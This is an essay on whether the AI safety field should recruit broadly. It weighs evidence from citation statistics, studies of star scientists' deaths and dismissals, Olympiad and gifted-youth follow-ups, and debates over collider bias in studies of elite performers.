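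An estimate from software falls inside this range. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) measured the impact of a programmer's contribution by how many other software packages came to depend on it. Its main analysis covered about 14,000 careers and calculated how strongly the impact of one work correlates with that of the same person's later works. Lasting differences between people keep even distant works correlated, whereas the correlation due to momentum from an earlier success fades as works get further apart. The lasting differences explained about 25% of the variance in impact.

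Ibrahim and Zaki are less certain about how much of a programmer's continuing success is momentum. In their main analysis, lasting differences between programmers accounted for only 19% of the correlation between neighbouring works. But they had no dependency records for January 2020 to August 2022, and filled the gap with smoothed values that look like momentum. Without those values, the figure was 35% in one half of their data and 100% in the other. They found no sign that generative AI had changed the role of lasting differences, but their margin of error was wide enough to hide a considerable change.

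These shares are all for single works. The scientist's share is larger over a career because luck averages out. The median physicist in Sinatra and colleagues' sample wrote about 28 papers. Among physicists with that many papers, Q explains about 86% of the variance in average log c, even with the low estimate of 18% for a single paper. For the best of the 28 papers, Q explains about half. Premise 2 is therefore reasonably secure if it means that some scientists' papers consistently attract more citations than others'.

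But a real and lasting difference between scientists need not be large. The variances that Sinatra and colleagues report also show how heavy-tailed the scientist's own contribution to impact is.

| Quantity, among long-serving physicists | 99th percentile relative to median | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of a single paper | 12 times | 10% |
| Number of papers in a career | 3.8 times | 4% |
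| Personal factor Q | 2.9 times | 3% |
| Q and number of papers combined | 7 times | 7% |

The top 1% of physicists by Q account for about 3% of the total, the same share Daniel and Todd report for cooks and mail carriers. With the larger variance that Janosov and colleagues found in physics, the share is 4.4%. Combining Q with the number of papers gives 7%, because physicists with a high Q also publish slightly more. So most of the tail in citations per paper comes from luck, and the part due to the scientist is fairly mild by comparison.

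Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that their sample contains only people who had survived many rounds of selection, and no one who left science after a few papers. The entrants a recruiter chooses among therefore vary more widely than the people in the sample. Even so, figures such as "the top 1% of papers get 10% of the citations" are a poor guide to how much people differ.

### Fame without talent

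A scientist's Q could be stable for reasons other than talent. Sinatra and colleagues note that their mathematics would be the same if Q reflected education, institution, gender, subfield or publication habits. For similar reasons, Ibrahim and Zaki treat their lasting factor as a mixture of skill, visibility and position.

Some models produce a heavy tail without any differences between people. *One look at the rating of scientific publications and corresponding toy-model* (Klebanov, 2017) describes a model in which all scientists face the same chance of rejection by journals and each citation makes another more likely. The distribution of an author's total citations then has a tail so heavy that its average is infinite. Klebanov compares treating highly cited scientists as an elite to treating lottery winners as successful businesspeople.

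If this were the full explanation, though, an author's papers would do no better as a group than papers by other people. Kaur, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) tested this on 996,288 author records in *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact*. For each author they created 1,000 artificial "clones" with the same number of papers from the same years and disciplines, and gave each paper the citation count of a random real paper from that year and discipline. They then compared the author's h-index with the clones'. (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) By chance, about 2% of authors should score more than two standard deviations above their clones. In fact 23% did, and another 11% scored more than two standard deviations below, a pattern that separate luck for each paper can't produce.

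Luck that sticks to a person can. Simkin built a simulation in which nobody has any talent but reputations last:

1. A thousand scientists each publish 25 papers.
2. In the first round, the papers receive 25,000 citations at random.
3. In each later round, scientists mostly copy citations from the round before. The more citations an author already has in total, the likelier they are to copy a citation of that author's work. The probability rises with the logarithm of the total.
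4. One citation in ten is a self-citation, which goes to a random paper by the same scientist.

Each round represents six months, so 20 rounds cover the ten years over which Sinatra and colleagues counted citations. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If every paper had its own luck, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. The simulations also produced distributions of Q and p similar to the real ones. Simkin adds that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of their lottery model's predictions. With the correct calculation, the Q-model still fits Simkin's simulated data better than the lottery model does, but by much less.

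There is some evidence for copying on this scale. Simkin and a colleague had earlier estimated, from misprints that spread between reference lists, that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. About 400 papers cite an article that a publisher invented to show authors how to format references. Scientists also keep citing retracted papers, and in one study 92% of those citations treated the retracted work as sound.

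However, the simulation shows only that reputation could produce the pattern. Simkin added the self-citations after an earlier version failed to match the data, and a model with adjustable rules can be made to fit many patterns. Prizes provide a partial check, because juries don't simply count citations. Simkin looked for winners of the Abel Prize, a top mathematics prize, on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists and found only 6 of 22 (27%). Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on it. But fewer than 1% of all mathematicians were on the list, and Simkin accepts that the prizewinners' higher share rules out completely random citation. Sinatra and colleagues likewise found that Q identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or the h-index did. Fame may influence juries too, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

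Citation records alone can't show how much of the inequality is due to scientists' ability, because a lasting reputation would also make a person's papers do consistently well. Klebanov shows this formally for a simpler case, in which authors' papers are rejected at different rates. The formula for citations is the same whether those rates differ because of ability or for some other reason, such as the authors' choice of journals.

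If Q is mostly ability, recruiting more people brings in more who can do outstanding work. If it is mostly reputation, recruiting more people only changes who becomes famous, and the field would do better to give little-known researchers the time and resources it now gives to well-known ones. Q is probably a mixture of both, because the prize data are hard to explain without real differences in ability and the grant data without cumulative advantage. Talent therefore explains at most 18% to 46% of the spread in citations per paper.

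### The Ortega hypothesis

In 1930 the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. Each of them works on a small, specialised problem, and the results add up. If he was right, a field that trained only its future stars would deprive them of the work they build on.

Cole and Cole tested the claim in 1972 by looking at the references in important physics papers. Those papers mostly cited work by prominent physicists and made little use of minor papers, so Cole and Cole suggested that science could manage with fewer scientists. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) later found a similar citation pattern in the life, health, physical and social sciences, where highly cited papers rely more on other highly cited papers than less-cited papers do.

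Critics object that a reference list is an incomplete record of what a scientist used. MacRoberts and MacRoberts compared the text of papers on the history of genetics with their references, and found that the references covered only about 30% of the influences evident in the text. The omissions are probably biased. If scientists prefer to cite eminent colleagues for ideas that several people had, as the Matthew effect implies, citations will understate how useful minor contributors were. Scientists with few citations also teach, review papers, maintain instruments and discover that promising ideas don't work. Most of this work never appears in a reference list, although leading researchers may depend on it.

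Even if minor papers were useless, the people who wrote them might not be. Under the random-impact rule, the best physicists also write many papers that attract little notice. Nobody can tell beforehand which papers will succeed, so a field can't get the important ones without the rest.

The most serious difficulty is that Cole and Cole identified the important physicists after the fact, whereas a field that wants to train fewer people must choose them before they have done their work. To get an idea of how much this matters from the Q-model, suppose that all physicists write equally many papers and that someone removes the half with the lowest Q. With the variances from Sinatra and colleagues, physics would lose about 6% of the papers in the top 1 in 1,000 by citations. With those from Janosov and colleagues, it would lose about 0.1%. If half of the physicists were removed at random instead,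 it would lose 50%. Whether science could manage with fewer scientists therefore depends on how well departments can judge people at entry, and the references in established physicists' papers contain no information about that.

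## What happens when a field gains or loses scientists

Citation records show who published a finding, but not whether someone else would have published it a year later. To learn how much a field depends on particular people, economists have studied sudden gains and losses of scientists that were unrelated to the state of the research. In these natural experiments, they compare the affected scientists or topics with similar unaffected ones.

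### What a star's coauthors lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studies how a star scientist's unexpected death affects their coauthors. It classes 10,349 American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, as stars because of their grants, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 112 died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. The study follows 5,267 medical-school researchers who had written papers with those 112. It matches nearly all of these coauthors with someone who had a similar career stage and publication record but had worked with a star who did not die.

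After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to their matches, with each paper weighted by how often other scientists cite its journal. Some of this fall came from the end of joint papers, but the coauthors' output without the star also fell, by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing.

The average star had 47 coauthors, so a 5% fall in their combined output equals the output of roughly two and a half of them. The average star had published only 1.6 times as many papers as the average coauthor, so a star's influence on other people may be worth more than the star's own papers. However, this estimate counts a lost paper more than once if several of the coauthors would have written it together.

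The coauthors probably lost a source of ideas rather than just a patron who helped them get grants and contacts. If they had lost only a patron, the money would have gone to other scientists and science as a whole would have lost little. Coauthors of stars with ties to government grant panels did no worse than the rest, and neither did those who worked at the star's own institution. But the estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6% for the others. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that some stars had helped their coauthors by influencing journal editors.

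*Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) supports this reading with a new sample of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and 9,263 star-coauthor pairs. Si and Wang measured the distance between two researchers' expertise using the journals each had published in. After a star's death, high-quality output fell significantly only among coauthors whose expertise was close to the star's. The number of papers fell among both the closest and the most distant coauthors, perhaps because the distant ones could not easily replace the star's skills.

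Neither study compares the deaths of stars with those of ordinary scientists, so neither shows that losing a star hurts colleagues more. The nearest evidence compares stars with each other. Coauthors of the most cited quarter lost about 11% of their output and coauthors of the other stars lost about 3%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Citations may also be the wrong way to identify the scientists who matter most to their colleagues. The economist Fabian Waldinger mentions later work in which coauthors also lost a lot of output when the person who died was unusually helpful.

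### Whether others take over

A star's coauthors are only a small part of a field, so Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at everyone who worked on the star's topics. Their larger sample included 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, some after a long illness. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used a computer program to find the articles closest to it in content, and treated each group of articles as a small subfield. They compared the 3,076 subfields of the dead stars with 31,142 built in the same way around papers by living stars.

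After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 21% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Because the collaborators had written only 11% of the subfield's papers, the total rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. Judging by citations, the additional work was good, since non-collaborators published 38% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1% in the life sciences and no more that ranked in the bottom quarter.

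Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They took up its main questions but drew mostly on ideas from elsewhere. The stars had rarely been in a position to keep them out, since only three of the 452 sat on a government grant panel in their last five years and another three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Consistent with this, non-collaborators' output rose 13% after the deaths of the more cited stars and 4% after the deaths of the less cited ones.

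These subfields did not shrink when they lost someone in the top 5%, so such people seem easier to replace than their citations suggest. But a count of papers can't show whether the newcomers made the discoveries the star would have made. The median star was 61 at death, so the study measures the loss of the last years of a career, when some stars' subfields were already losing momentum. A recruiter has to consider the whole career.

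The replacements were mostly working scientists who moved from other topics. Their total output did not rise, so other subfields lost roughly what the star's subfield gained. This may not be a gain for science as a whole, but it is for a field whose members consider its problem more urgent than most. AI safety could benefit in the same way by recruiting established researchers from neighbouring fields.

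### Students, colleagues and departments

The largest sudden loss of scientists that economists have studied began in April 1933, when Germany's new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. Most university professors were civil servants, and by the end of 1934 German universities had dismissed 18% of their mathematicians, 14% of their physicists and 13% of their chemists. The 41 dismissed mathematicians had produced 47% of the profession's output, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians while some departments lost none, so Waldinger could compare departments with very different losses.

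The dismissals severely harmed students. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by the average citations to its professors' earlier papers, and used the dismissals to isolate changes in quality unrelated to the students. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation fall in quality.

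| Outcome for a doctoral student | Average | Effect of the fall in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | −13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | −10 percentage points |
| Had at least one lifetime citation | 30% | −16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | −6.3 |

These effects are much larger than the losses among the American coauthors. They may reflect more than the loss of teaching, since a student whose professor had fled also lost a source of introductions and recommendations. The sample leaves out students who gave up before finishing, so the full damage could have been greater.

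Professors who stayed in Germany fared much better. In the working paper *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), Waldinger found that scientists who lost colleagues in their own department were no less productive afterwards, even when the colleagues shared their specialty. But losing a coauthor of average quality reduced output by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The abstract of the published version, Waldinger (2012), repeats the result for departments but not the one for coauthors, and adds that even very good scientists had no effect on their local colleagues.

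In both the German and American results, working near a star matters less than working on the same problems. But in Germany, only people who had written a paper with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years became less productive, while in the United States, productivity fell almost as much for people whose last joint paper was older.

The dismissals harmed departments for longer than they harmed the scientists who remained. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of universities. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Losing stars was especially harmful because they attract other successful scientists. So a department can decline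 for a long time because it appoints weaker successors, even if nobody who stays becomes less productive.

### Newcomers who attract people and newcomers who displace them

Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patents in the research fields of émigré chemists with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors grew by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so the three economists repeated the analysis using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again found a substantial increase.

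The growth came mainly from inventors new to these fields, and those already working there did not become much more productive. The émigrés' largest contribution was therefore to draw other people in, which would not show up in a count of their own patents. Patents are a narrow measure, though, and reflect little of basic research.

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians had a very different result. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart during the Cold War and specialised in different areas. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) uses this difference to compare Americans whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet strengths to Americans whose research did not.

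Members of the first group published less than the comparison group after 1992, though they should have benefited most if new ideas make everyone nearby more productive. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstandingly successful paper. The total output of established American mathematicians shrank, the newcomers' papers roughly filled the gap, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole had grown much. They later found that Americans tended to leave fields that many émigrés had joined.

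The most likely reason is that universities had few new posts and journals had few extra pages. When an excellent Soviet mathematician took a post, somebody else did not get it. The study's totals may also understate how much the newcomers raised the quality of the field, because if journals publish a nearly fixed number of papers, better mathematics can't increase that number. But the established mathematicians' losses were real and included some of the best work, which matters most to the heavy-tail argument.

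Chemists faced looser limits, because a company can hire another chemist if it expects a profitable product, and patent offices don't cap the number of patents they grant. This difference may explain why the émigré chemists attracted people to their fields while the other émigrés displaced people from theirs, although the two studies also differ in period, subject and measure of output.

### When places and mentors do not grow

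Where the number of posts is fixed, a recruit's contribution is the difference between their work and the work of whoever would otherwise have had the post. Suppose 100 newcomers to the imaginary heavy-tailed field compete for 20 new posts. The 20 people hired add 560 units on average if employers choose at random, and 2,000 units if employers can identify the best 20.

Now suppose a larger programme trains 200 newcomers for the same 20 posts. Random hiring still adds 560 units, so the field gains nothing from the second hundred newcomers and wastes the cost of training them. Perfect hiring adds 3,800 units, because the 20 posts now go to two exceptional people and 18 strong ones. So when the number of posts is fixed, extra recruits are valuable only to the extent that employers can tell which candidates are better, and broad recruiting depends on an ability that employers don't have if premise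 3 is true.

A shortage of mentors has a different effect, because mentors can divide their time. If trainees learn in proportion to the hours they spend with a mentor, doubling the intake halves what each trainee learns and leaves total learning unchanged. If a mentor's main contribution is a good choice of problems, a whole group can share it, and doubling the intake reduces what each trainee learns by much less. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that Waldinger concluded from his research that big is beautiful in doctoral supervision. It also reports that the students of highly cited professors suffered most from the dismissals.

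This suggests that a programme short of mentors should consider giving its best ones larger groups before it appoints weaker ones. Group size must have some limit, since an exceptional researcher with 30 trainees would have little time for research. German doctoral students had also taken four or five years of courses already, so they could probably work with less help than someone new to a field.

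### How much of this applies to AI safety

The most obvious difference between AI safety and American mathematics in the 1990s is that AI safety is growing fast. Growth creates posts, so newcomers should displace fewer people than in a field with a fixed number of posts. But they will still displace some if the number of applicants rises faster than the number of jobs. Few people in AI safety have held their posts for long, so newcomers are more likely to displace other applicants than established researchers. This is less visible than a professor's move to a lesser university, but the field loses just as much if the displaced applicant would have done equally good work.

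The finding that leading scientists matter greatly to their students probably applies even more strongly to a young field, which has few textbooks and few people to learn from. It supports spending heavily to recruit and keep good mentors. It also means that part of an exceptional researcher's value comes from training others.

The evidence on outsiders is harder to apply to AI safety. The field is small enough that a few respected people can influence which problems others consider worth studying, so it may well discourage unconventional newcomers as the stars' subfields did. Yet Azoulay and colleagues point out that some gatekeeping could help a young field, because shared assumptions and methods allow people to build on each other's work. Their data come from mature subfields and can't show whether it does. The researchers also expect insiders to have the advantage where research needs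 expensive, specialised equipment. Some AI safety research needs large computing budgets or access to a company's unreleased models, so an outsider with a good idea may be unable to test it.

The most important difference is that the émigré chemists, the Soviet mathematicians and most of the outsiders who entered the stars' subfields were trained scientists, many with a substantial record. Their success is good evidence for recruiting experienced researchers from other fields, even in large numbers if there are posts for them. None of these studies examined what happens when a field admits more beginners without strong credentials, which is the part of broad recruiting that people in AI safety disagree about most.

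## Follow-up studies of talented young people

Beginners have no research record, so recruiters have to judge them by other signs of talent, such as examination results or prizes. Several studies have followed talented children and teenagers into adulthood to see how many became outstanding researchers. These studies are a demanding test of premise 3, because talent that is visible at 13 or 18 should be at least as visible when people apply for a research fellowship.

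### Mathematical Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition to which each country can send up to six school students. They attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

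The table shows how later achievements rose with the score, controlling for the contestant's country and year. The last column gives the difference for 11 extra points (one standard deviation).

| Outcome | Average contestant | Each extra point | Eleven extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point | +11 percentage points |
| Mathematics publications | about 3 | +2.6% | +33% |
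| Citations to them | about 34 | +4.3% | +60% |
| Invited speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | +0.1 percentage points | +1.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points | +0.3 percentage points |

The score made the most difference to the rarest achievements. Eleven extra points raised the average chance of a doctorate by half, but more than doubled the average chance of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule also found that Olympiad gold medallists who went on to a doctorate were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people who earned doctorates at the ten leading mathematics departments. Only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won one, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

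Points on the harder Olympiad problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones, which suggests that the scores reflect real differences in ability, whether innate or due to practice. A medal might also help a career directly, for example by getting the winner into a better university, but that would not explain why the harder problems predicted more, because medals depend only on a contestant's total score.

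Olympiad problems, though, are unusually close to the work they predict, and they still leave out much of what research involves, since each has a known solution that contestants must find alone in a few hours. Other tests predict less well. Agarwal and Gaule mention a Finnish study in which visuospatial intelligence, measured at entry to the army, correlated only weakly with becoming an inventor. An Olympiad score probably predicts success in AI safety less well than success in mathematics, because much AI safety work consists of choosing problems and judging inconclusive evidence.

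### Children with exceptional test scores

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 people since 1971, according to Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50 year study teach us about giftedness* (2022). Most of them took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at the age of 12 or 13. The exam was hard enough at that age to reveal large differences between them, whereas nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum at 17.

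*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes a follow-up of more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability for their age. After 25 years, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific publication or a patent, and there was no threshold above which more ability stopped making a difference. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population.

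The most able participants scored at a level that only 1 in 10,000 children their age reach. Of 320 such people, 44% earned a doctorate, compared with fewer than 2% of the general population. About 15% held a patent, compared with 1%, and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. Of 259 equally able people from a similar programme at Duke University, 37% earned a doctorate, 9% held a patent and 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university.

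An earlier follow-up by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, compared 380 people from the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 graduate students at leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s, the two groups were about equally successful, for instance in obtaining good academic posts. So one exam at age 12 identified a group that did about as well as the students whom top departments had chosen with ten more years of evidence.

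No single test covers every kind of talent. In the late 1970s, 563 participants also took tests of spatial reasoning. By age 48, 160 of them had published scholarly work or obtained a patent. Their mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variance in the type of work they had done, and adding spatial reasoning raised this to 18%. Engineers and inventors tended to be strong in spatial reasoning, so a programme that tests only mathematical and verbal ability could overlook some of them.

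These results make premise 3 hard to defend in its strongest form, since a good test can identify people whose chances are many times better than average. But both projects began with people who had already done well, so they can't show how many outstanding researchers did not stand out when they were young.

### Early stars and adult stars

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets with 34,839 leading adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers. Some of the studies followed young stars as they grew older, and others traced adult stars back to their youth.

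The data on sport are the most complete. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18% later did so as seniors, in the open-age category. Of the senior internationals, 28% had been junior internationals, so 72% had not. Güllich and colleagues combined the two percentages into one measure of overlap, the share of all athletes who were elite at either stage that were elite at both. If p is the forward percentage and r the backward one, the overlap is

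1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1).

With p = 0.18 and r = 0.28, the overlap is about 12%, so nearly 90% of the people in either the junior or the senior elite were in only one of them. The review gives similar figures when it compares the world's top ten chess players under 14 with the adult top ten, and the best school leavers with graduates of leading universities.

This measure of overlap can understate how well early performance predicts later success, because it also falls when the two groups differ in size. According to the review, children in the top 1% of cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large as the first, so the two would be 80% different even if every one of those children became a top earner.

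A second finding is more surprising. Among people who reached a very high level as adults, the very best had tended to do worse in their youth than those just below them:

- World-class athletes had been behind athletes who only reached national level.
- The 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had ranked lower by citations early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won.
- Chess players who reached the world's top three had a peak rating 48 points above that of players ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points behind them at the age of 14.

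The best adults also had broader backgrounds. The typical world-class athlete had practised two other sports for nine years, and Nobel laureates had more experience in other disciplines and occupations than winners of national awards. In science this difference was 0.58 standard deviations, which would give the average laureate more such experience than about 72% of the national award winners.

Güllich and colleagues conclude that "early top performance is not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes seeking future world-class performers. They recommend looking for young people who are above average but not at the top, and who have practised in several disciplines.

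### Base rates

In a post excerpted on bubbles.town, the computer scientist Alex Dimakis argued that the review made two classical statistical mistakes. The first was neglecting base rates. Ordinary young performers vastly outnumber outstanding ones, so they can supply most of the adult elite even if each has only a tiny chance of reaching it.

An invented sport with 100,000 young athletes shows how this works. The numbers fit the percentages in the review.

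| | Junior internationals | All other young athletes |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 950 | 99,050 |
| Later become senior internationals | 171 | 440 |
| Chance of doing so | 18% | 0.44% |
| Share of all senior internationals | 28% | 72% |

A junior international is about 40 times as likely as another athlete to reach the senior level, yet nearly three quarters of senior internationals were not junior internationals. Güllich and colleagues make the same point. They report that junior internationals are 49 times as likely to succeed, but this figure is a ratio of odds. In the invented sport, the odds ratio is also 49, and the ratio of probabilities is close to the 40 that Dimakis gives.

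Base rates matter even more when the group identified in childhood is smaller. If 1 in 1,000 people in the general population gets tenure at a research-intensive university, then exceptionally able children, 7.5% of whom did so, had 75 times the usual chance. But only 1 child in 10,000 is in that group, so it would fill fewer than 1% of the posts.

Selection based on a very strong early signal can therefore still miss most of the people who eventually do best. This seems to support broad recruiting, but finding the rest would require training many more people. If the sport trained another 950 athletes chosen at random from those who were not junior internationals, it would gain about four future senior internationals. To include half of the future senior internationals, instead of 28%, it would have to train about 30,000 more people.

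No real programme would choose the extra athletes at random. The juniors who narrowly missed international selection surely had a better chance than 0.44%, and a coach might know which of the others were improving fast. Admitting more people is worthwhile as long as the programme can still roughly tell which of the remaining athletes are promising, and the number of stars it missed doesn't show whether it can.

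### Berkson's paradox

Dimakis's second objection is that the negative relationship between early and adult performance among the elite may reflect Berkson's paradox, also known as collider bias. When two factors both affect whether someone enters a sample, they can be negatively correlated within that sample even if they aren't in the population. Healthcare Economist's *What is collider bias* (2022) explains the paradox in the context of medical research. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) suggests a comparison with professional basketball. Height is a great advantage there, so short players need exceptional skill to reach the top league, and those who reach it do well.

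Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 young athletes are early stars. Some of the 10,000 become world-class adults, and others reach the level just below. All the world-class athletes keep a funded place in a national squad. At the level just below, early stars keep their places because of their reputations, but only one in ten of the other athletes keeps a place.

| | Early stars | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Young athletes | 1,000 | 9,000 |
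| Become world-class | 100 | 180 |
| Reach the level just below | 300 | 900 |
| Reach the level just below and keep a funded place | 300 | 90 |
| Share who are world-class, among all young athletes | 10% | 2% |
| Share who are world-class, among all who reach either level | 25% | 17% |
| Share who are world-class, among those with funded places | 25% | 67% |

In the whole population, early stars are five times as likely as others to become world-class. But among athletes with funded places, early stars are much less likely than the others to be world-class. They make up 77% of the athletes just below world class and only 36% of the world-class ones. This pattern arises because athletes without early success had to be world-class to be sure of a funded place, and it doesn't show that early success holds people back.

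Michel Nivard made this argument in a 2025 preprint, *Negative associations between early and adult performance arise from collider selection bias*. In a passage quoted by the Danish blog Punditokraterne in *Selektions bias*, Nivard writes that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that restricting the sample to the elite reverses the relationship. Nivard demonstrates this in the preprint with simulations in which both early and adult performance affect who enters the elite.

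That condition matters because selecting on adult performance alone weakens a simple positive relationship but does not make it negative. In the invented example, if a sample includes everyone who reaches either level as an adult, early stars are still more likely to be world-class (25%, compared with 17% of the others). The objection is therefore strongest where early success helps people stay in the sample. This is plausible for athletes, because junior success brings funding and squad places, and for Nobel nominees, because scientists tend to nominate colleagues with established reputations. It fits chess less well, since a place in the world's top ten depends on a player's adult results. However, the chess comparison involves only 15 players who reached the top three and nine who did not, so it is weak evidence either way.

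Another possible explanation is that people without early success vary more as adults, which could make them more common among the very best than among good performers. This wouldn't require a biased sample, and the review doesn't separate it from the effects of selection.

Güllich and colleagues considered whether their findings could come from range restriction, which weakens correlations in groups whose members are similar, or from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. They answered that neither would explain why the relationship among the elite is negative, or why early specialisation is associated with more success among juniors but less among world-class adults. Their answer does not address Berkson's paradox, which can produce both patterns.

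The 2026 preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and career data from chess and athletics to examine this problem. It finds that the apparent effect of early predictors depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researcher defines the elite. Selection can also make weak positive and weak negative effects look the same. The same doubt applies to the finding that the very best had broader backgrounds, because someone who spent years on other subjects may have needed more ability to reach the top group.

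Despite these criticisms, the finding that most adult stars were not early stars still holds. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026) accepts it but warns against claiming that early success does harm. The finding does not justify avoiding the best young performers. In the invented sport with 100,000 athletes, a programme that turned away junior internationals would lose the group with by far the best chance of becoming adult stars.

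A pattern created by selection can still help someone choosing from the selected group. A sponsor who could support only athletes with funded places would do well to prefer those who were not early stars, since 67% of them are world-class. Similarly, if a fellowship's shortlist favours graduates of famous universities, a candidate who reached it without that advantage may well be stronger than the rest. This is a reason to read such candidates' applications more generously, but only if they have already passed a demanding test.

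### Talent that nobody finds

The Olympiad data also show that many talented young people are easy to identify but never become researchers. Only 145 of roughly 380 gold medallists earned a doctorate in mathematics, though some of the others no doubt did valuable work elsewhere. Contestants from poorer countries were the least likely to become researchers.

Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants with the same score from the same year. Those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries. They also produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations. (Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56%, which treats differences in logarithms as percentages.) The gaps for middle-income countries were smaller but went in the same direction.

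If contestants from low- and middle-income countries had been as productive as those from rich ones, contestants overall would have produced about 10% more publications and received 17% more citations. Contestants from lower-middle-income countries account for nearly half of the missing publications, and there were twice as many of them as contestants from low-income countries. A recruiter who looked only at the poorest countries would miss much of this talent.

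The reasons for the gaps are less clear. Contestants from poorer countries might have trained harder for the competition, in which case the same score would indicate less ability. They might also have cared less about mathematics itself and more about getting into a good university. But rich countries usually have better training camps, and poorer countries have weaker universities and offer less money for research. Agarwal and Gaule found no evidence that medallists from low-income countries had moved into other academic subjects or visible jobs in industry instead.

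All these people had reached the Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists, so their people were about ten times as likely to win gold as people elsewhere. Part of this gap comes from the limit of six contestants per country, since China and India could send only 12 people between them. But much of it probably reflects talent that nobody noticed or trained. Women are another likely source of missed talent, as they made up only 10% of contestants even in 2018.

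Similar gaps exist within rich countries. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and that children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as children born in Alabama. People who might have become inventors in other circumstances are often called "lost Einsteins". Agarwal and Gaule point out that this gap is much larger than the one they found among Olympiad contestants, who had already overcome many obstacles by their late teens. This suggests that much of the loss happens long before anyone could apply for a research fellowship.

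Admitting more applicants is a poor way to reach people who never apply. Suppose a fellowship receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them from low-income countries, and admits 100 people at the same rate from everywhere. If it doubles its places, it admits five more people from low-income countries and 95 more from elsewhere. If it keeps its 100 places but attracts another 500 equally good applicants from low-income countries, it admits about 37 people from those countries instead of five. It is also more selective, with 15 applicants for each place instead of ten.

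More places would help if selectors undervalued people from poorer backgrounds, for instance by giving too much weight to famous universities and referees. Such people would then be common among those who narrowly missed a place. But correcting the criteria would be cheaper than admitting everyone above a lower bar. For applicants who cannot afford to move, or who support a family, a lower bar would help less than money.

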